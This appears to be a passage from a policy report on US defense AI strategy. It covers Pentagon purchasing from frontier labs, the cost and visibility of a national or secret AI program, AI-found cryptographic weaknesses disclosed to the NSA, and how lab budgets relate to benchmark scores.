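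The threat of exclusion probably affects other suppliers too. Contractors may become more careful about airing disputes with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Hegseth told Anthropic that no other vendor had raised its concerns. A vendor with such concerns now has a strong reason to keep them to itself, which would deprive the department of warnings from the people who know the models best.

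### Is buying a good bargain?

Buying from frontier labs costs the Pentagon less than building its own models would. A research program large enough to produce one frontier model might cost $2 billion to $3 billion with staff, and the Pentagon would have to keep paying to stay current. Instead, it has agreements worth at most $800 million in total with four labs whose other customers and investors pay for nearly all the research. It can also make the labs compete for its business. When talks with Anthropic failed, the Pentagon already had Gemini on GenAI.mil, and it added two more models within six months.

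Critics worry that buying from frontier labs makes the Pentagon dependent on them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a company may decline the department's business, but that a vendor creates uncertainty for commanders if it reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government has conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than similar models, so switching suppliers does not solve the problem.

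If the Pentagon trained its own model, it would know what data went into the model and which behavior the training rewarded, and it could retrain the model if something went wrong. But like the labs, it would still have to run tests to learn what the model can do.

Dependence is most serious when one lab has a capability that the others lack. In April 2026, a month after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a risk, the company briefed senior officials and then announced Mythos, a model it was making available for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and the press reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use the model. The four-supplier arrangement works well for drafting memos, where Gemini can replace Claude, but it offers less protection when the government urgently wants a new model,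 because its existing models lack the new skills and the other labs may be months behind.

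## Could a government build its own frontier program, openly or in secret?

The US government could probably set up a frontier program in about a year if it took over companies' existing chips and teams. Building one from scratch would take two years or more. Private AI spending has passed that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program as a share of the economy, so a new state project would have to compete for chips, power and people that companies have already claimed. A secret program could plausibly train a single frontier model, but a program large enough to keep pace with the leading labs would be very hard to hide.

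### How large a crash program could get

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant systems at least as good as people at every mental task. This was the top recommendation of 32, MeriTalk reported, but the commission attached no budget to it. Axios (2025), which interviewed two commissioners, reported that both parties broadly wanted to outcompete China.

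Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what such a program could buy. They work with Epoch AI, and they assumed that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's AI computing and spend the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. Those shares were 0.4 and 0.8 percent, or $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the economy of 2025. Their calculation for the Apollo share runs as follows:

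1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on hardware. Chips improve by 30 percent a year for the same money, so the total buys as much computing power as $779 billion would at 2025 prices.
2. Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic.
3. Running at 40 percent of maximum speed for 100 days, the hardware performs about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

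As a check, Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's sales and estimated that the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. At the same efficiency, those chips would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹, about 500 times the largest training run known at the time and 10,000 times GPT-4's. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined how large training runs could become by the end of the decade, given supplies of power, chips and other inputs. A national project would reach a size similar to that projection about two years sooner.

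Berg and Ho's estimate of the project's power demand looks too low. They put it at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7, but they seem to have assumed that a chip running at 40 percent of its maximum arithmetic speed draws only 40 percent of its maximum power. A chip still draws much of its power while it waits for data. Without that assumption, the estimate rises to about 18 gigawatts.

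The estimated size of the run is also an upper limit, because it assumes that no chips are used for experiments. If the final run used only a tenth of the project's computing, matching the share of OpenAI's 2024 research spending that went to final runs, it would be ten times smaller. The supply of text is another limit. By a common rule of thumb, developers get the most from a training run with about 20 tokens per parameter, so 2 × 10²⁹ operations would call for roughly 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI has estimated the world's stock of usable public text at around 300 trillion tokens.

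A government may not need anything that large. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is 0.05 percent of Berg and Ho's figure.

### Private spending has passed Manhattan and Apollo

US output is now around $32 trillion a year, so the Manhattan Project's peak share of output would be $128 billion today, and Apollo's would be $256 billion. The four big hyperscalers will spend an estimated $480 billion to $635 billion on AI in 2026. The table shows how much hardware each sum would buy, using the middle assumptions from the earlier estimate of what the AI Arsenal would buy. The last column assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of maximum speed.

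| One year's spending | Share of US output | Chips | Power | Operations in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Arsenal request, $46 billion | 0.14% | 0.4 million | 0.9 gigawatts | 7 × 10²⁷ |
| Manhattan peak share, $128 billion | 0.4% | 1.7 million | 3.3 gigawatts | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Apollo peak share, $256 billion | 0.8% | 3.3 million | 6.7 gigawatts | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Four companies' AI capex, $480–635 billion | 1.5–2.0% | 6–8 million | 12–17 gigawatts | 1.0–1.3 × 10²⁹ |

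The first row overstates the Pentagon's effort, since its request covers several years. That row counts only the $33.7 billion for procurement as hardware and buildings. The last row slightly overstates the American effort, because some of the companies' data centers are abroad.

As a share of economic output, the companies are spending about four to five times as much as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, and about twice as much as Apollo. In today's money, the whole Manhattan Project cost only about $35 billion, less than the AI Arsenal request, but share of output is the better guide to how much a country gives up for a project. By that measure, companies can now fund AI on the scale of Apollo without a government.

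However, this money is spread across competing companies, and much of their hardware serves customers. No one has put a whole year's purchases into one training program. A state project could more easily concentrate resources than increase total spending.

### What would hold up a new program

A program funded at the Manhattan Project's share would need 1.7 million chips in a year, a fifth to a quarter of what the four companies are buying for AI in 2026. Chipmakers have already promised most of their output to those companies and other customers. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and new factories take years to build. In the short run, extra money mostly raises prices and changes who gets the chips. Berg and Ho also note that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt a national project, could cut off the project's hardware supply.

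Power plants above 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho think a national project could instead use gas-fired plants that developers already plan to install in 2027, with a combined capacity of 8.8 gigawatts. Much of that power is already intended for data centers, so the project would again be taking capacity from someone else. It would also need 18 gigawatts, about twice what those plants can supply.

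xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, though 16 months is normally considered very quick for a project that size. If Congress began a reconciliation bill in January 2027 and took the average 148 days to pass it, a site built in 16 months would not open until October 2028, even if the Pentagon signed contracts immediately. Secure construction would probably delay the opening until 2029.

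The program would also need experienced leaders, who are hard to recruit under federal pay and clearance rules. Extra chips would not remove every delay, because developers scale up their training runs in steps and fix what breaks at each one. Three tenfold steps at six months each would take a year and a half. Berg and Ho suggest that such scaling problems help explain why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected.

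### Taking over capacity that companies already have

A government in a hurry would do better to redirect existing chips than to wait for new ones. The mildest way to do this is a priority order under the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon can rate an order DO, which a supplier must fill before unrated orders, or DX, which a supplier must fill before both. The US-China commission wanted a DX rating for the AI supply chain. The Manhattan Project had a comparable rating, AAA, and still had to borrow thousands of tons of silver from the Treasury because copper was scarce.

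A rated order to Nvidia under the Defense Production Act could send the Pentagon chips that Microsoft had expected, but it could not make TSMC produce more, since the act does not bind a Taiwanese company in Taiwan. The government would also need an appropriation to pay for the chips.

Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition powers lapse in 1953, although Berg and Ho assume that the act lets the government requisition power plants. The president can still allocate materials, services and facilities under the act, but presidents have seldom used that authority since the early Cold War, and companies would challenge a sweeping use of it in court.

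Consolidation would bring companies' computing power under one program without changing who owns it. The Defense Production Act could also be used for this, because it protects companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, equal to about a year of normal growth.

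The gain from pooling chips depends on whose chips are included. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's lab together used the equivalent of about 3.9 million H100s, a little over twice OpenAI's share. Reaching four or five times OpenAI's share would mean taking chips that serve customers, and businesses that rely on these models would notice within minutes.

Nationalization would give the government the most control. President Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917 under a wartime law, and the government ran them until 1920. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 without a law authorizing it, the Supreme Court ruled against him. A president would therefore probably need authorization from Congress to take over an AI company, and the Constitution would require fair compensation. Anthropic's employees alone hold stock worth an estimated $232 billion, five times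 the AI Arsenal request.

For that price the government would get chips, code and model weights, but it could not keep the researchers, who are free to resign and could easily find other jobs. Contracting with a willing lab would be far cheaper. The lab's existing team could train a model for the government on the lab's own machines. This is the fastest way to get a state-directed frontier model, but the government would depend on the company as much as it does now.

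### The arguments over a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a state project whether or not anyone recommends it. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that officials would become frightened around 2026 or 2027 and start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He thought private start-ups could not handle such a technology safely.

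The first half of that prediction has held up fairly well. President Trump has created a Super Intelligence Task Force under the director of national intelligence, and Congress is considering bills that would let the government block dangerous models. But officials have so far moved toward supervising the labs. The one large construction plan, the AI Arsenal, has no funding, and Congress has not provided any despite fear of AI.

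Espionage is the most practical reason for the state to step in. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. The public cannot check that claim, though the labs are obvious targets. Stronger physical security, staff vetting and hardware protection would help, and the government could provide all three to private labs without building a model itself.

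State ownership also does not guarantee secrecy. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the Manhattan Project's bomb design, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that rivals would respond to a US pursuit of decisive advantage with espionage, then cyberattacks on training runs, and possibly physical attacks on data centers. A huge government site would be easy to find, and its purpose would be obvious.

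This argument has some force, since drones struck three Amazon data centers in 2026, but those strikes came during a war and hit private buildings. If a rival fears the capability itself, a private lab that develops it first should alarm the rival almost as much as a state project would. However, a state project also clearly signals military intent, which could lead a hesitant rival to act.

The research organization Forethought weighs several of these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* and finds the overall balance very unclear. It tentatively opposes centralizing because that would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor to check it, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, and the developer would be closer to the US government.

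Forethought notes that a single project would have fewer systems to protect but might provoke larger and earlier attacks. It suggests that centralizing could lead China to blockade Taiwan. Centralizing could also make it harder to pause when a pause mattered most, because leaders who had justified the project as a race would find it difficult to stop.

The concern about power seems the strongest of these because it does not depend on guessing how China would react. Competing labs give the government other suppliers and researchers other employers, and they make it more likely that an outsider will discover a dangerous capability that one developer has missed or hidden. With a single project, courts, inspectors and legislators would have to provide those checks, and secrecy would hinder them. The counterargument is that a few companies already hold much of this power and answer to investors.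 Consolidation would be easier to defend if Congress first decided who would oversee the combined project.

### Why a secret program is conceivable

Intelligence agencies have been years ahead of the public before. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. American academics published equivalent methods, now known as public-key cryptography, in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ kept its earlier discovery secret until 1997.

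The NSA, the US government's codebreaking agency, knew about differential cryptanalysis by the mid-1970s. This method attacks a cipher by tracking how small changes in the input affect the output. IBM's cipher designers had also discovered it and kept it secret. Academics did not publish the method until around 1990.

Cost would not rule out a secret AI program either. The administration requested about $115 billion for intelligence in fiscal 2026. A research program that produced one frontier model might cost $2 billion to $3 billion including staff, or 2 to 3 percent of that request. Keeping pace with frontier companies would cost far more. Anthropic's computing bill is nearly $10 billion a quarter, which over a year would take about a third of the intelligence request.

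The cryptographic precedents are also weaker than they look. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson needed time and ability but almost no equipment, and an agency can hide three mathematicians much more easily than a data center.

### What would give it away

How visible a program is depends on its size. The table compares two clusters of B200-class chips, one that could do 10²⁶ operations in about two months and one that matches the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

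| | Enough for one model | Matching Anthropic in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100-equivalents | 50,000 | 1.2 million |
| Chips | 22,000 | 530,000 |
| Cost of computing equipment | $1.1 billion | $26 billion |
| Power | 44 megawatts | 1,060 megawatts |
| Share of the world's AI computing power, January 2026 | 0.3% | 8% |

An agency could hide the smaller cluster. The NSA built its Utah data center for about 65 megawatts, which would be enough to power it. Outside estimates of chip sales are too imprecise to reveal that 0.3 percent is missing. The larger cluster would need a gigawatt-scale grid connection, visible cooling equipment and a noticeable share of Nvidia's output. Utilities, suppliers, local officials and anyone with commercial satellite images could see some of this.

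Recruitment leaves traces too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb. Frontier labs now publish so little that an observer can infer less from silence, but the field is small enough for colleagues to notice if a dozen leading researchers left their companies without explanation.

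An agency can more easily get a copy of a company's model and cheaply adapt it with classified data than train its own model in secret. This could give the agency secret capabilities in a narrow field such as code-breaking, but it would still rely on the company for general ability.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published evidence that a commercial model could do original code-breaking research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

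Findings that affected cryptography in use stayed private for months. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, that their progress on the relevant mathematics was much faster than expected. On December 2 the NSA and two other agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks the same day to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

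Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms.

On the public record, private labs made the discovery and the government learned of it from them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, supports that account. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid". But the centre had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA. His statement does not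 rule out that the NSA already knew.

In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspects that it did, and believes the attack affects elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic. In 2015 the NSA dropped a common 256-bit curve from its approved list and kept a 384-bit one, yet accepted a lower security level from the older RSA method. It also advised suppliers not to spend heavily on moving to elliptic curves. The NSA's new guidance still allows the 2015 list as a stopgap, and Wang doubts the agency would trust the larger curve so readily if it had only just learned of the attack.

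The pattern is suggestive but has innocent explanations. The NSA already required the 384-bit curve for top secret information before 2015, so dropping the smaller curve may have been part of a move to a single standard. The agency cited progress in quantum computing as the reason for its advice to suppliers. Wang presents his theory as speculation. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, concludes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency knew.

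Even if Wang is right, that would not be evidence of a secret frontier model. No AI system of 2015 could have found such an attack, so the NSA's mathematicians would have found it. An agency that leads in one branch of mathematics can still be far behind in training general models.

The NSA asked the labs to pause their cryptography research, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so, according to two people quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei was less sure that all of them had. The request does not settle whether the labs had overtaken the NSA. The agency would want a pause if they had, but it would also want one if it had been using the weakness for years and wanted to keep it secret.

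The pause is better evidence about control, because the NSA got companies to halt a line of research without owning their chips or employing their staff. VandeHei also reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The NSA is now considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see significant results first. It is unclear whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

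Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that the government is right to make such decisions about code-breaking. Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One person quoted by Geo News said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead.

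## Does the biggest spender train the best model?

Amazon plans more capital spending in 2026 than any other company, $220 billion, but in early December its best model was about six months behind the leaders. Anthropic, which has the leading public model, will spend about an eighth as much on computing, much of it rented. Still, all the developers near the top spend tens of billions of dollars a year. A large budget seems to let a developer compete without determining who trains the best model. Even if a defense ministry could raise that much money, it would face the same uncertainty.

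### Budgets and scores

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI and Google are close behind (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), but Meta's Muse Wonder scores only 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026).

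When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index on October 27, Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places. The next model scored 50, so xAI's Grok models scored at most 50. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, with other models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a separate scale for tracking models over time.

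| Developer | 2026 spending | Best model | Intelligence Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | About $29 billion on computing | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion on computing | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google | $195–205 billion in capex (Alphabet) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Moonshot AI | Not published | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion in capex | Muse Wonder | 44 |
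| DeepSeek | Not published | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 |
| xAI | Not separated from SpaceX's | Grok | 50 or less in October |
| Amazon | $220 billion in capex | Ergo | 14 points below Kimi on the Progress Index |

The Anthropic figure assumes the company spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. Microsoft, with $170 billion in capex, mostly sells access to models that other companies trained.

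Among the five American developers with a known budget, the order by spending is nearly the reverse of the order by score. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is −0.7 or −0.9, depending on whether Ergo or Muse Wonder ranks higher. This does not mean that spending on data centers makes models worse, because capex includes chips that a company rents to others. Some of Amazon's chips, for example, train and run Claude.

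The computing power each lab uses is a fairer measure. At the end of 2025, Meta's lab had over 80 percent as much computing power as Anthropic, yet its model now scores 21 points lower than Anthropic's.

### Meta and xAI

Meta had money, chips and years of experience when its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. It also previewed a much larger version, Behemoth, but did not release it. Meta's capital expenditure that year was about $72 billion. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. It also offered researchers some of the largest pay packages in the industry. About 16 months later, Meta released what Gerut called its first frontier model.

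Meta's spending did help. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and well ahead of Google in seventh. Google has since passed Meta by a wide margin. A separate version of Meta's model, Muse Wonder Full, had the best score on one of the index's nine tests in October, but it too scored no more than 50 overall.

xAI had the fastest known AI supercomputer in March 2025 but has not stayed at the frontier. In August 2026 its Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an older version of the index, level with OpenAI's best model and two points behind Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). That was five points more than Grok 4.5 had scored just over a month before.

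On November 10, Elon Musk said that the next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, International Business Times UK reported. He expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. That would not necessarily make Grok 5 the best model, because Fable 5.2 scores six points higher than Opus 5.5.

Amazon is a weaker example of high spending without a leading model. It builds data centers mainly for customers, and it owns part of Anthropic, so it profits from the leading model without training it. Amazon (2026) emphasized speed and low cost when it announced Ergo. Ergo's six-month lag is therefore weak evidence of what Amazon could do if it put most of its chips into one model.

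### How DeepSeek and Moonshot follow on less

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are Chinese companies that release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek became famous for the low reported cost of training DeepSeek V3. According to the model's December 2024 technical report, the final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts estimated that the company's servers had cost more than $1 billion.

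Even so, V3 was remarkably good for the money. According to SemiAnalysis, it scored 94.1 on a set of four benchmarks, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was released seven months earlier. Raschka calculates that DeepSeek's next major model, R1, was 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out. DeepSeek has since fallen further behind, and its best model now scores about half as high as Fable 5.2.

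Moonshot has taken its place as the closest follower. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a level that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since October 23, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and measured from that date the lag was 52 days. But the leading labs use new models internally before they release them, so Moonshot is further behind what those labs have than these figures suggest.

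Moonshot's budget is not public. The closest published figures are for Z.ai, which in early 2025 was spending about $370 million a year on research compute, about 2 percent of OpenAI's total computing budget for 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores 32 on the index, far below Kimi.

Better training methods explain only a little of the saving. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer that trains its model 93 days after the leader needs less computation by this factor:

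6^(93/365) ≈ 1.6

At MIRI's highest estimate of 60-fold a year, the factor is still only 2.8. A follower can save more on research, which costs a leading lab several times as much as its final training runs. A company that can see from papers or the finished product which approach succeeded can skip many of the failed experiments.

A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many prompts and training its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check its logs.

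If the accusation is right, the copying would have cost Moonshot only about $425,000, assuming 5,000 tokens per exchange and $25 per million tokens. The exchanges would total 17 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained its earlier K2 model. Copied answers can teach a model how to reason through a problem or use software tools, but Moonshot still had to pretrain a strong model itself.

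Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which probably explains part of the gap between Kimi and the leaders. The restrictions cannot explain why Kimi scores higher than Ergo and Muse Wonder, because Amazon and Meta can buy any chip on the market.

### How the choice of test changes the gap

Kimi was three points behind the leader on the previous version of the Intelligence Index and is 12 points behind on the current one, although neither model changed. In the new version, 60 percent of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, by accident or otherwise, and developers tend to prepare their models for the tests that customers look up. But Artificial Analysis also changed the subjects tested. Kimi has the highest score of any model, 67 percent, on one set of tasks in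 a computer terminal, but it scores 34 percent on the newly added scientific tasks, compared with 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

Amazon's own results show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, Kimi scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, both ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On tasks that Amazon took from its own businesses and kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Ergo may have beaten Kimi on these tasks because Amazon designed Ergo for this kind of work.

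Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary for similar reasons. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks a model can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public and eight private benchmarks.

| Estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months |
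| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

A defense ministry should plan for the longer lag, because its own work is a private test that no outside developer has practiced for.

The choice of test matters less for which labs are at the top. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. The same two models lead Epoch AI's index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and despite their high ranks, neither met the organization's standard for its staff.

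The score also depends partly on how much is spent on each answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task at its highest setting, so a ministry that ran 100,000 such tasks a day would pay about $970 million a year. Even a free copy of the best model would be expensive to run at its highest setting.

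### What money is needed for

A large budget appears to be necessary to lead. No developer with a small budget is near the top of the index, and the amount needed has grown quickly. A developer does not need the largest budget, though, since Anthropic leads while spending about three-fifths as much as OpenAI. Budgets and rank are also linked partly because a good model attracts customers, whose payments buy more chips.

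Meta and xAI are strong evidence that money is not enough to lead. Both are still spending and may yet catch up, but a government deciding on a budget needs to know what the money will buy by a certain date, and neither company could have promised that.

Staying close behind the leaders also takes money, but apparently hundreds of millions of dollars a year instead of tens of billions. The evidence for this is thinner, because it comes from a few Chinese companies, and the best of them publishes no accounts. Followers would have to pay for more of the research if the leaders published less, blocked copying more effectively or kept their best models to themselves for longer.

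### What a defense ministry would lack

A defense ministry with Anthropic's budget would initially lack the feedback Anthropic gets from its customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed labs could pull ahead of open-weight developers by training directly on user feedback. When a programmer rejects a model's code or asks for a correction, the lab learns where the model fails. The Pentagon could collect some feedback through GenAI.mil, but mostly about office work. Commercial services have hundreds of millions of users with far more varied problems.

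Engineering experience would take longer to acquire. Meta had trained large models for years and could hire almost anyone, but its rebuilt lab needed more than a year to produce a competitive model. A ministry would be building its first team, under federal pay and clearance rules.

The labs also improve their models faster than governments normally make decisions. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 at the beginning of September and Fable 5.2 in November. The time between the first and last of these releases is about how long Congress takes, on average, to get a reconciliation bill from budget resolution to law. A ministry that already had funding would not need a new law for each version, but it would need one for any change its appropriation did not allow.

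Failure is also easier for a company. Meta could give up on Behemoth and reorganize its lab without explaining itself to auditors or a congressional committee. A defense program that wasted several billion dollars on a weak model might not get a second chance. There are exceptions, such as the race for driverless vehicles that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held across the Mojave Desert in 2004. No vehicle got further than eight miles, but DARPA held the race again the next year and five finished. The prize was only $2 million, though, and Congress is much more tolerant of failure when less money is at stake.

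### What it has that the labs don't

A defense ministry has data that no lab can buy, such as radar recordings, intercepted signals and records of real operations. This data could make a model much better at military tasks but would do little for its general ability, which comes from a far larger and more varied body of text and from practice on many kinds of problems. Classified data is therefore a better reason to adapt a strong model than to train one from scratch.

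A government can use legal powers to get chips and information before other customers, but it cannot use them to ensure that an experiment succeeds. So these powers are most useful to a ministry that wants something the labs already have.

A defense ministry's most distinctive advantage may be that it can fund research for decades without needing revenue, while Anthropic has to earn enough to cover its computing bills. Long-term funding suits problems with few paying customers, such as proving that a model contains no hidden behavior, but is less suited to a race for the best model because chips and methods go out of date within a few years. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing program, which produced useful hardware and software but came nowhere near its goal of machine intelligence.

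Given these strengths and weaknesses, a ministry could more plausibly follow the leaders than overtake them. But its model would have to be better than those it could get for free. The Pentagon can download Ergo, an American model about six months behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, and run it on its own computers. Training a similar model would make sense mainly if the Pentagon needed to control what went into it or feared that American companies would stop publishing weights.
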